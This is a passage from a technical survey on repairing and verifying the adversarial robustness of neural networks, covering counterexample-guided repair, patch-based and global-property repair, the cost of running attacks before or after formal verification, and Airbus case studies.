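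The problem is linear only because the edited weights come after the last ReLU. An edit to an earlier layer can switch units on or off. If the engineer lowers the first unit's weight on x1 from 1 to w, the unit outputs 0.6w at (0.6, 0) when w is positive and 0 when w is negative. With many units and several layers, this switching makes finding the smallest edit to a single layer NP-hard.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the switches by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are active. The second copy uses that pattern of active units to compute the values. The repair edits only the second copy. In the example, the unit then outputs 0.6w for every w, including negative ones, so the output depends linearly on the edited layer's weights. For any single layer, their tool, PRDNN, can therefore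 find the smallest edit that corrects all the listed points, or show that no edit to that layer can correct them all. The method works with any activation function.

The repaired model is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. With w = 0.5, the first unit's output near (0.3, −0.3) is 0 just outside its active region and −0.15 just inside it. Only a verifier that supports this design can check the repaired model.

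### The repair loop

The edit to a = 0.6 guarantees the right answer only at (0.6, 0). When the engineer runs the verifier again, (0.6, −0.6) still fails. The first unit outputs 0 there, so cutting its weight made no difference, and the margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Cutting the second weight to 0.8 raises the margin there to 0.04, which is now the lowest on the square.

The linear relaxation cannot prove this, because its lower bound is −0.32. Splitting on the two units proves it in three cases:

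| Case | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| First unit inactive | 0.04 |
| First unit active, second inactive | 0.28 |
| Both units active | 0.04 |

The repair also moves the boundary between the classes, from x1 = 0.5 to about 0.71 along the line x2 = 0. The input (0.65, 0) lies outside the square that needed repair, but its margin rises from −0.3 to 0.09, so it changes class. If its original class was correct, the repair has introduced an error.

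The engineer kept the first edit and added a second, cutting the weights by 0.6 in total. Setting both weights to 0.8 gives the same worst margin with a total cut of 0.4. The boundary then moves only to 0.625, so (0.65, 0) keeps its class. It is therefore better to keep the counterexamples, discard the earlier edit and solve the problem again from the original weights.

This is how counterexample-guided repair works:

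1. Find the smallest edit to the original network that corrects all the counterexamples collected so far.
2. Run the verifier on the edited network.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the collection and return to step 1. If it proves the property, stop.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether this loop always ends. Their answers depend on the model and on the verifier. The first four rows assume that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the input with the lowest margin:

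| Setting | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, inputs in a box | yes |
| Neural network, bounded set of inputs | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded set of inputs | no |
| Verifier that may return any counterexample | no, even for a linear model |

The loop ends for linear models because the worst counterexample always lies at one of the input set's finitely many corners, and a corner stays corrected once the loop has corrected it. In a neural network, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the set and move after each edit. If the set is unbounded, the counterexamples can diverge to infinity. Local robustness falls in the third row because its perturbation set is bounded. Nobody has proved that the loop always ends in that case, which is the one this pipeline needs.

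Boetius and colleagues illustrate the last row with the model θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The smallest valid θ is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, and correcting it finishes the repair in one round. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward 1/2. The loop raises θ to each of these values in turn and never gets past 1/2.

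A safety margin prevents this. If every edit must leave at least 0.01 to spare at the collected points, θ rises by more than 0.01 per round and the loop ends within 100 rounds. The same argument covers neural networks on a bounded set, provided that every edit succeeds and the network's slope stays below a fixed limit. The network is then also correct in a small neighbourhood around each corrected point, and only a finite number of such points fit into the set. But for images, that number is far too large to be a useful limit on the number of rounds.

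Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop ends, the final edit is a minimum of the whole repair problem. If each step finds only a local minimum, the final edit is also only a local minimum. The proof does not apply to a loop that keeps earlier edits, as the example with 0.6 and 0.8 shows.

The theoretical weakness of ordinary verifiers caused little trouble in the experiments. On networks for handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance, searching for the worst counterexample often saved rounds, but each round took so much longer that repair was usually slower overall. Using attacks to find counterexamples helped more. On the digit network, a PGD attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and its counterexamples sometimes had lower margins. The fastest approach was to run the attack until it found nothing more, then switch to the verifier. Repair often took several more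 rounds after the switch.

### Repairing a whole region at once

PRDNN can also repair a region without a loop. Inside the square at ε = 0.6, the example network is linear on each of four triangles, so the lowest margin on each triangle lies at one of its corners. The triangles' only corners are the centre of the square and its four corners, so a repair that gives these five points a margin of at least 0.04 gives every point in the square at least that margin. Only two constraints in the linear program matter, 1.2a ≤ 0.96 at (0.6, 0.6) and 1.2b ≤ 0.96 at (0.6, −0.6), and solving it once gives 0.8 for both weights.

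According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, computing all the linear pieces is practical for large networks if the region is a line, and for medium-sized networks if it is a flat surface. This is enough for some real problems, such as their example of a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% on foggy images. A clear digit, its foggy version and the images with every amount of fog in between form a line, and the tool can repair the network for all of them.

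It is far too little for local robustness on images, because a perturbation set with 3,072 pixel values has 2³⁰⁷² corners even before the network divides it into pieces.

### Patches that switch on near a known failure

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes PatchPro, a tool that repairs a network without changing its original weights. For each input that needs repair, PatchPro trains a small extra network, the patch, and adds its output to the original network's scores. An indicator switches the patch on only when the incoming image lies within ε of the stored input.

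To train a patch, the program uses a linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the perturbation set. It adds up the positive bounds and adjusts the patch to reduce the total. A total of zero proves the repair, because no wrong class can then outscore the correct one anywhere in the set. If training stalls, the program splits the perturbation set into smaller boxes and continues.

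A simple patch for the example network adds 0.24 to the margin everywhere in the square at ε = 0.6. This raises the worst margin from −0.2 to 0.04, and (0.65, 0) keeps its class because the patch is off there. The correct class is the same throughout the square, so the patch has little to learn once the indicator has detected the square. PatchPro's patches are usually a single linear layer. In a CIFAR-10 test by Chi and colleagues, one patch shared by all the inputs corrected at most 18.2% of the given adversarial examples.

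They report provable repair in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets. The proofs cover only part of this:

| Data | Networks | ε | Basis for the 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 | proof |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, one safety property | 35 | region fixed by the property | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4/255, 8/255 | attacks only |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 2/255, 4/255 | attacks only |

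The image tests used up to 1,000 adversarial examples, each with its own patch, and training 1,000 patches for a digit network took 12 to 21 minutes. For the larger image networks, computing bounds through all the layers would have taken too much computation, and the bounds would have been too loose. PatchPro therefore attacks the network, records the values that the attacks produce near the network's end, and trains the patch on the smallest box containing them. Other images in the perturbation set can produce values outside this box, so a bound on the box proves nothing about the whole set. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that repairs from this version are not provable.

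Their comparison also shows that a point repair may achieve little. The table covers one digit-classification network, tested at ε = 0.1 with 100 adversarial examples. APRNN is a successor to PRDNN that keeps the ordinary network design. REASSURE adds small networks that correct individual linear pieces, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Method | Given examples corrected | Perturbation sets that withstood AutoAttack | Accuracy lost (points) |
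|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| APRNN | 100% | 0% | 0.1 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 94% | 57% | 0.7 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The three provable methods in the first rows met their guarantees, but AutoAttack still found a failure near every repaired point. Across all the digit tests, at most 2.5% of the perturbation sets withstood AutoAttack after repair with PRDNN. Adversarial training corrected slightly fewer of the given examples but protected far more of the area around them. PatchPro's developers ran the comparison, so the exact figures need independent confirmation, though the weakness of point repair would be expected from the method.

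PatchPro's results on images outside the repaired sets are harder to believe. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one of the networks classified 93.4% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. That equals its accuracy without an attack, so AutoAttack caused no new errors. The leading network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at the same ε.

The likely explanation is how PatchPro chooses patches for a new image. It switches on all the patches for the class that the original network predicts for the unaltered image, and keeps them on for every altered version. A deployed system receives only the altered image. If an attacker has changed a stop sign so that the original network classifies it as a speed limit sign, the system would switch on the speed limit patches, which favour the wrong answer. Chi and colleagues recognise that a misclassified input may get the wrong patches, and suggest first detecting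 adversarial examples with another method. An evaluation of the complete system would have to attack that detector too.

### Repairing a global property

A global property covers inputs that nobody has listed. Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO*, require that a small change to any input in a large region changes the network's output by no more than a limit κ:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ κ for all x in the region and all allowed changes x′.

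Individual fairness has the same form. If only a person's age changes, for example, a credit score should hardly change.

REGLO first searches for places where the network is steep. If the output changes by more than κ between two inputs, the network must be steep enough somewhere between them to produce that change. A ReLU network has a constant slope on each linear piece, so a mixed-integer program can search for the steepest piece, exclude it and search again. A steep piece may not contain a violation, because it may be too small for the output to change much.

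REGLO then computes the smallest edit to the last layer that keeps the output change within κ on all the pieces found. Editing only the last layer does not move the borders between the pieces, and it makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also global. The edit can make the network steeper elsewhere, so REGLO searches again, and later edits must meet the bound on the old pieces as well as the new ones. Since a ReLU network has finitely many pieces, Fu and colleagues conclude that a complete search ends with a network that satisfies the property.

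A repair always exists, because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant, but the resulting network is useless despite being perfectly robust. Smaller repairs can also make a network less useful, as the example network shows. If both inputs may move by 0.1, its margin can change by 0.2. Cutting both output weights to 0.5 limits this change to 0.1 but moves the boundary along x2 = 0 from 0.5 to 1.

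On three small security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, REGLO satisfied the global property in between three seconds and nine minutes, with accuracies of 93% to 99%. In other experiments, Fu and colleagues did not search every piece but repaired 30 randomly chosen areas. The results below are for networks with standard training:

| Task | Limit κ | Largest change found by attack | Proven limit after repair | Accuracy before and after |
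|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, all ages | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.29 | 76.6%, 75.6% |
| Credit risk, ages 25 to 54 | 0.01 | 0.0053 | 0.039 | 76.6%, 69.3% |
| Traffic signs, one class | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 98.1%, 97.4% |
| Traffic signs, another class | 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 98.1%, 90.9% |

Repair reduced the proven limit considerably, from 12.5 to 0.29 in the first row, but none of the four networks is proven to meet the required κ. In the first row, the attack found a change almost three times κ, so that network still violates the property. The other three cases are unresolved.

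The fall to 69.3% leaves the network scoring about the same as one that calls everyone a good risk, because about 70% of the people in this credit dataset are good risks.

### Editing activity instead of weights

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) uses a heuristic method that gives no guarantee. It records which neurons are active, and how strongly, while the network processes ordinary and adversarial inputs. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of record, and DeepProv identifies the neurons that contribute most to the distinction.

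It switches off neurons that are active only under attack. For other suspicious neurons, it pulls the value towards what is typical for ordinary inputs:

new value = value − α·(value − typical value), with α between 0 and 1.

The paper's pseudocode also multiplies the difference by its sign. Taken literally, this would push a value that is too low even lower, which contradicts the description in the text.

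Suppose the first unit of the example network typically outputs 0.1 and α is 0.5. At (0.6, 0), its output falls from 0.6 to 0.35, which raises the margin from −0.2 to 0.05. At (0.6, −0.6), its output rises from 0 to 0.05, and the margin falls to −0.25. DeepProv therefore tests each edit on data. It adds the change in ordinary accuracy to the average change in accuracy under the chosen attacks, and discards the edit if the total is not positive. An edit can pass even if it lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat.

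Changing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average across two image datasets and two malware datasets. In some cases, switching off one neuron improved it by 20%. The changes are chosen using particular attacks, so the gain may be smaller against other attacks. As with adversarial training, every attack must be rerun from scratch on the edited network.

### What happens to the earlier certificates

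Any edit to the weights voids the earlier certificates, even for inputs that the edit was not meant to affect. The original example network assigns (1, 0) to the other class and is provably robust there at ε = 0.3, with a margin of at least 0.4 for that class. Both edits repair the square around (0, 0), but after the edit to 0.6 and 0.8 the network is no longer robust around (1, 0), since it fails at (0.7, 0.3) with a margin of −0.08. The edit to 0.8 and 0.8 keeps it robust there, with a margin of at least 0.12.

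Verifying the whole test set again after every edit can take days. Incremental verification saves time by reusing parts of the old proofs. Its simplest form bounds how much the edit can change the output. Fu and colleagues use such a bound to limit the side effects of their repairs. When only the last layer is edited, the output changes by at most the size of the edit times the largest possible values entering that layer.

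Around (1, 0) at ε = 0.1, for example, the original margin is at least 0.8 and neither unit can exceed 1.2. Cutting the two weights by 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the margin by at most 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.72, so at least 0.08 remains and the input is still proven robust. At ε = 0.3, the margin could fall by up to 0.96, which is more than the old margin of 0.4, so the verifier has to run again. This shortcut requires the old lower bounds, so an engineer should save them along with the verdicts.

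When the verifier must run again, it can start from the old list of cases. Suppose the engineer has proved the edit to 0.6 and 0.8 at ε = 0.6 and then decides to use 0.8 for both weights. A fresh search would compute five bounds, one for the whole square, two after splitting it on the first unit, and two more after splitting one of the halves on the second. Starting from the three final cases requires only three bounds, each equal to 0.04. The verifier still computes a new bound for every case, so a poor choice of starting cases slows the search but cannot produce a false proof. For an edit to the last layer, the verifier can also reuse the old limits on all the earlier neurons.

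A patch with a reliable indicator preserves more of the existing certificates. If a perturbation set does not overlap any region where a patch switches on, the network behaves exactly as before on that set, and the old certificate still holds. This advantage disappears if the system also assigns patches to new images, as PatchPro does.

### Deciding when to stop

Khedher and colleagues do not specify when a repair is good enough, and the tests of PRDNN show that correcting all the collected counterexamples does not suffice. The engineer should therefore set a stopping rule before the first edit, and accept a repair only if it meets four conditions:

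1. Every collected counterexample has a positive margin, with some room to spare.
2. On fresh inputs that played no part in the repair, certified accuracy or accuracy under attack meets the requirement.
3. The attacks on those inputs include some that the repair did not use. If PGD supplied the counterexamples, the final test should include Square Attack and, if the repair added a component such as an indicator, an attack designed for that component.
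4. The loss of ordinary accuracy stays below a fixed limit, and so does the number of inputs that change from a right answer to a wrong one.

The last condition has two parts because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as when an edit corrects the answers for 300 images and breaks them for 300 others. In Chi and colleagues' tests on the aircraft networks, PRDNN corrected all the given counterexamples but changed the network's answer on an average of 88.8% of the separate test inputs. Those inputs had no correct labels to compare against, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

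An engineer can use each batch of fresh inputs for only one decision about a repair. If the repair fails on a batch and the engineer uses the failures to improve it, the next version needs a new batch. With 10,000 spare images, the engineer could set aside ten batches of 1,000. If the repaired network misclassifies no image in a batch that the original classified correctly, the engineer can be 95% confident that this happens for fewer than about 0.3% of all such images. A stricter limit needs larger batches, which leaves fewer attempts.

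The rule also needs a maximum number of rounds, because the loop may never end. If the rounds run out, or if no edit meets both the robustness requirement and the accuracy limit, the engineer has to retrain the network, choose a different design or accept a smaller ε.

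## Which stage should run first

Running either stage first saves work in the other. If a verifier proves an input robust, no attack on it can succeed, so an engineer can skip the attacks on that input. Starting with attacks lets the engineer skip the verifier on any input with a counterexample, since no proof exists for it. The better order depends on how many inputs each stage settles and how long it takes. Attacks are often much faster, because a verifier can run for hours on a fragile input that an attack breaks in seconds.

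### Two orders in one proposal

Khedher and colleagues recommend both orders in their 2024 paper without explaining how they fit together. They put formal evaluation first in the abstract and introduction, but in the section on robustness testing they advise developers to start with attacks because formal evaluation can take a lot of computing time. They consider it "very early" for formal evaluation if the attacks succeed, and recommend adversarial training first.

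Running adversarial tests before formal verification makes sense during development, because a developer who spends three days certifying a network and then retrains it has to certify it again.

Taken literally, however, the advice would postpone verification forever, because attacks succeed on some inputs of practically every image classifier. Even on the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, they succeed on about one image in five. A more workable rule is to start verifying once accuracy under attack meets the requirement, since certified accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under attack. If a company requires 65% certified accuracy and the network gets only 60% under attack, no verifier can show that it meets the requirement.

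### What the tools do

Many verifiers start each verification problem with a quick search for a counterexample. NNV does this by sampling, then moves from loose approximations towards exact analysis. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's developers adapt this sequence to each benchmark, so the analysis sometimes starts with a tighter approximation or the exact method.

SuperSimple stops after PGD and two linear relaxations, the second with adjustable slopes, and never splits the problem into cases. Its results therefore show how far the cheap stages get on their own. The last row gives the totals for the regular track, and the others give five of its benchmarks:

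| Questions | Refuted by SuperSimple | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Proven by SuperSimple | Proven by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected image classifiers | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Image classifiers with certified training | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |

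SuperSimple refuted 85% as many questions as the winner but proved only 27% as many. On the fully connected image classifiers, it came within five verdicts of the winner. On CIFAR-100, it refuted as many questions as the winner but proved none, partly because the proposers had filtered out the questions that were easy to prove.

The totals are only a rough guide. Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple as a participant in 17 benchmarks, although its own entry lists every benchmark, so some of its missing verdicts probably come from benchmarks where it settled nothing. It also ran without a graphics processor, while the winner had one. It is unclear from the published count which stage caused its 14 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Even so, a standard attack found most of the counterexamples in this competition, and most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds, which favours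 running an attack early and an exhaustive search late.

The first attack also has to be effective. On CIFAR-100, NNV, which starts by sampling, refuted 12 properties, while its successor n2v, which uses PGD, refuted 32.

### Attacks that speed up a proof

An attack can also shorten the search for a proof. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a method that merges neurons to make a network smaller. The smaller network's margin is never higher than the original's, so if the smaller network is robust, the original is too. If the smaller network fails on some input, the program runs the original on that input. If the original also fails, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

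In the example network, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed x1 + ε, so a single unit can replace both:

g = 1 − 2·ReLU(x1 + ε).

| ε | Lowest value of g | Original margin at (ε, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The small network proves robustness |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | False alarm, so the program splits the unit |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Real counterexample |

An earlier tool, CEGAR-NN, ran the verifier Marabou on the simplified network in every round. Zhao and colleagues noticed that an attack can easily find failures in a crude simplification, so they run PGD first and call Marabou only if PGD finds none. In the example, PGD on g moves straight from (0, 0) to (ε, 0), so the rounds at ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.6 need no verifier. At ε = 0.6, it also finds a counterexample that PGD on the original network misses because it stalls at the same starting point.

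This goes further than attacking the original network once before verification. Zhao and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN already did that, but that a single attack does not speed up the verification that follows.

The tests covered 45 aircraft networks, with a limit of three hours per question. In one set of 90 questions the property always holds, so every proof needs at least one call to Marabou. The new tool averaged 1.00 calls, compared with 2.24 for CEGAR-NN. The attacks took 0.26 seconds on average, while verification in CEGAR-NN took 1,007 seconds.

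The new tool solved 62 of the 90 questions and CEGAR-NN solved 41, but speed explains only part of this difference. On 28 questions, Marabou wrongly reported that a simplified network satisfied the property. The attacks avoided these errors by finding counterexamples before Marabou ran. Attacking first can therefore also protect against some bugs in a verifier.

On another 900 questions, almost all about fragile inputs, the new tool was on average about 30 times as fast as a version that called Marabou in every round. A single attack on the original network might have saved much of that time, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

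*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, uses an attack to shrink a mixed-integer program. Their tool, Agrify, searches for the counterexample nearest to the original input. Once an attack finds a counterexample, the nearest one cannot be farther away, so the program can exclude all inputs beyond that distance. This narrows the neurons' ranges and leaves fewer neurons undecided, so the program needs fewer binary variables.

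Around (0.45, 0) in the example network, a search up to distance 0.6 leaves both units undecided. If an attack first finds the failure at (0.55, 0), the search only has to go up to distance 0.1, where both units are always active and the margin is 1 − 2x1. The search can then find the boundary at x1 = 0.5, a distance of 0.05, without binary variables.

Using the distance to a known counterexample to narrow the search is useful for measuring how far an input is from failure. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no question at a fixed ε, because a counterexample within ε already answers the question, and one farther away doesn't reduce the region to search.

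Zhu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 69 times with Agrify. Their total times for four digit-classification networks show smaller gains: Agrify was 35.5 times as fast as MIPVerify on one network and 2.8 to 7.2 times as fast on the other three. The verifier Venus was four to eight times as fast as Agrify on those three, though it does not look for the nearest counterexample.

As described, Agrify checks only the highest-scoring wrong class by default, so a "robust" verdict would leave the other eight wrong classes unchecked. In the tests, it still reported the same number of robust inputs as MIPVerify on every network.

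### What each order costs

Suppose an attack takes time a per input and breaks a share s of the inputs it runs on. If an exhaustive search would take time T on each broken input, the attack saves s·T per input on average. Attacking before the search therefore pays when

a < s·T.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 inputs, bound propagation takes 0.1 seconds per input and proves 400 of them robust. An attack that takes two seconds per input then breaks 300 of the rest. The last 300 each need a 100-second search. Without the attack, the 300 broken inputs would need that search too.

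| Order | Bounds | Attack | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds, search | 100 s | none | 60,000 s | 60,100 s |
| Attack, bounds, search | 70 s | 2,000 s | 30,000 s | 32,070 s |
| Bounds, attack, search | 100 s | 1,200 s | 30,000 s | 31,300 s |

Adding the attack cuts the total time almost in half. After the bounds stage, 600 inputs remain, and the attack finds adversarial examples for half of them, so even an attack that took just under 50 seconds per input would save time.

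Swapping the order of the attack and the bounds changes the total running time by only 770 seconds. The method that takes less time per verdict should go first, where time per verdict is the method's time per input divided by the share of all inputs it settles. The bounds take 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 seconds per verdict and the attack takes 2/0.3 = 6.7 seconds, so the bounds should go first. If the bounds took 5 seconds per input, they would take 12.5 seconds per verdict, and the attack should go first. This rule works because no input can be both proved robust and successfully attacked, so running one method first does not reduce the number of inputs the other can settle.

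Attacking first saves much more time when the proof method is slow. In the cascade experiments by Maleki and colleagues, the semidefinite method took 156 minutes per image on a digit network, and PGD broke 58% of the images. If the semidefinite method took as long on fragile images as on the others, running an attack with that success rate first would have saved time overall if the attack took less than 90 minutes per image.

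Running a PGD attack before verification saves no time if the attack finds no counterexamples. It would therefore only add to the running time on the vision transformer benchmark, where few images have counterexamples, or on SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples PGD misses.

The rule also applies to stronger attacks. Suppose a 60-second attack would break 10 of the last 300 inputs in the example. Running it before the search would take 60 seconds per input and save an average of only 3.3 seconds of search, so it should run after the search. The engineer can then use it only on inputs that are still unresolved, where a counterexample would show that the network is not robust and a failed attack would be some evidence that it is.

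An engineer can estimate these times and shares by running every stage on a small random sample. T should be measured on the inputs that the attack breaks, because a search may find a counterexample faster than it completes a proof. If the search times out on those inputs, T is the time limit, and the attack also gives a verdict that the search would not.

Another option is to run the attack and the search in parallel, as Agate does. This gives an answer as soon as either succeeds, but uses computing power on both until then.

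### Order of work and strength of evidence

A proof supports a stronger claim than a failed attack, regardless of which stage runs first. This may be the best way to reconcile the two passages in Khedher and colleagues' paper. A developer can aim for a proof wherever possible, as they recommend in the abstract, and still run the attacks first to save time.

Skipping the attacks on proven inputs removes a check on the verifier. In the invented example, attacking the 400 proven inputs as well would take 800 seconds and raise the total from 31,300 to 32,100 seconds. Attacking everything first takes almost the same total time, so an engineer who wants this check loses little time by starting with the attack.

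Proof should still come first in some situations. After certified training, quickly computed bounds are often enough to prove robustness on many inputs. On very small networks, even an exhaustive search can be faster than an attack with many restarts. Proof also makes sense as the next step when a network has already withstood the planned attacks, since rerunning them would probably find few counterexamples.

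Verification should also run first after a small edit to the last layer, because saved lower bounds may re-prove almost immediately that the network is robust on some inputs, leaving fewer to attack.

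## Use in industry and the rules for assurance

The fullest published account of a staged evaluation in industry comes from Airbus. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues ran an attack, bound propagation and a mixed-integer program in sequence on the same inputs, and reported each method's verdicts and running times.

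### Stress predictions for aircraft parts

Maintenance schedules often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have similar wear and plan for the worst case. Scheduling maintenance for each aircraft separately would mean calculating the stresses from its actual flights, but ordinary simulations require too much computing to do this. Airbus therefore trained surrogate networks to imitate the simulations. Each network takes 216 loads as input, has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and predicts 81 stress values.

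These networks predict numbers rather than classes, so the requirement limits how much each prediction may change. When each load changes by up to 5%, a predicted stress between −10 and 10 may change by at most 1, and any other by at most 5%. An input counts as stable only if all 81 predictions stay within their limits.

The attack was PGD with 20 steps, aimed at each prediction in both directions. CROWN, a linear relaxation, then tried to prove the remaining inputs stable, and a mixed-integer program settled the rest. The table shows the results on 1,000 test inputs for two networks of the same design, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500:

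| Stage | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by PGD | 442 in 10.7 s | 448 in 11.5 s |
| Proven by CROWN | 554 in 2.0 s | 529 in 1.9 s |
| Proven by the mixed-integer program | 4 in 3.9 s | 23 in 307 s |
| All three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Mixed-integer program alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| PGD and mixed-integer program | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| CROWN and mixed-integer program | 267 s | 827 s |

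The full sequence was 16 times as fast as the mixed-integer program alone on one network and 3.4 times as fast on the other. On the 2-epoch network, almost all of the time saved came from the attack. Adding CROWN made little difference there because the mixed-integer tool starts with its own bound propagation, which settled all but four of the stable inputs. On the 500-epoch network, the attack and CROWN both helped, but the last 23 inputs still took 96% of the total time.

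Every input was resolved, so the exact share of stable inputs is known to be 55.8% for one network and 55.2% for the other. PGD had found every unstable input. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may require stronger attacks.

They mention running CROWN before the attack as an option but give no times for that order. CROWN took 3.3 seconds on all 1,000 inputs of the 2-epoch network. If the attack takes equally long on every input, running CROWN first would have saved less than five seconds on either network.

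Nearly half of the inputs failed, although Ducoffe and colleagues call their requirement very permissive. The requirement may be part of the problem. Suppose the true stress is one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so it may change by at most 1. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, so even a perfect surrogate would fail. An engineer could check for this by running the original simulation on the counterexamples. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

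The acceptable change in predicted stress also drops abruptly, from 1 at a prediction of 10 to about 0.5 just above 10. Most of the counterexamples were for predictions above 10. Each load changes in proportion to its own value, so a load of zero cannot change, and the proofs don't cover a sensor that reads slightly above zero when there is no load.

The networks were research prototypes and were not repaired in the study. Training them for longer did not make them more stable. Airbus was working on including stability in the training objective.

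### A runway object classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined another Airbus prototype in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from taxiing aircraft into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

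The researchers used the verifier Marabou to check three kinds of change around each correctly classified image:

- **Noise:** every pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- **Brightness:** all pixels change by the same amount b, which lies between −β and β.
- **Contrast:** every pixel value x becomes μ + c(x − μ), where μ = 0.2585 is a fixed mean and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

An ordinary verifier can handle brightness if the engineer puts a layer in front of the network that adds one extra input, b, to every pixel. With the original pixels fixed, the verifier searches over one number instead of 1,024. Contrast works the same way, with c as the only input, but the new layer's weights depend on the image, so each image needs its own version of the network. Noise and brightness can vary together because both are added to the pixels. Combining noise with contrast would multiply two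 unknown values, which most verifiers can't represent directly.

The table gives the number of images with each verdict. The last column follows by subtraction for noise, because the published counts leave out timeouts:

| Change | Limit | Proven | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
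| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 images. The other rows cover 1,097, because 48 images reached the 80-hour limit per image. A single query could take up to 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours).

For noise of 0.05, the true robust accuracy is between 17.5% and 61.1% of the full test set, a range too wide to be of much use. Elboher and colleagues used only Marabou, so the obvious next step is to run adversarial attacks on the 537 unresolved images. This might lower the upper bound considerably.

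They conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. Any image that is robust to noise of up to 0.1 must also be robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1, because such noise includes a uniform shift of 0.1. The size of the gap is more informative, with 1,073 images proven robust for brightness and only 14 for noise at that limit. When noise of up to 0.05 and brightness changes of up to 0.1 could occur together, the number proven fell to 194, from 235 for the noise alone.

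The study also reduces the work of checking many limits, because a counterexample at one limit holds at every larger limit and a proof holds at every smaller one. Elboher and colleagues checked 30 combinations of noise and brightness per image and could deduce 59% of the verdicts without running Marabou.

### The Confiance.ai process

Confiance.ai, the French programme behind the three-stage proposal of 2024, also gives companies an engineering process for assessing robustness. Awadid and Robert write that a company can test the model on perturbed data, evaluate it formally, or do both. Formal evaluation has technical requirements, such as compatible tools and a formal specification, but it also requires that formal proofs be acceptable as evidence, which does not depend on how fast the verifier is.

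For testing, the company must first state the requirement as the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour under a perturbation of a given strength. Suppose that a model for inspecting welds is right on 96% of clean images, and that the company tolerates a drop of two percentage points under a certain amount of blur. The engineer blurs the test images and measures accuracy again:

- At 95%, the model meets the requirement.
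- At 93.5%, it misses the requirement slightly, and the engineer can reduce the blur until the drop is within two points.
- At 70%, the engineer stops and reports the result.

Reducing the blur is a good way to find where the model starts to fail, but passing at a reduced level does not meet the original requirement, so the final report has to state the amount of blur at which the model passed. The process also does not define how large a miss can be and still count as slight.

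The threshold applies to the model's average behaviour on a test set, so individual inputs can still fail. Meeting it is also little evidence of robustness to an attacker unless the perturbations include attacks. One of the programme's tools runs the PGD and DeepFool attacks, but the others mostly imitate perturbations with physical causes. AIMOS, for example, uses Gaussian noise for electrical interference, blur for camera vibration, missing pixels and columns for a failing sensor, and defocus for a change in the lens.

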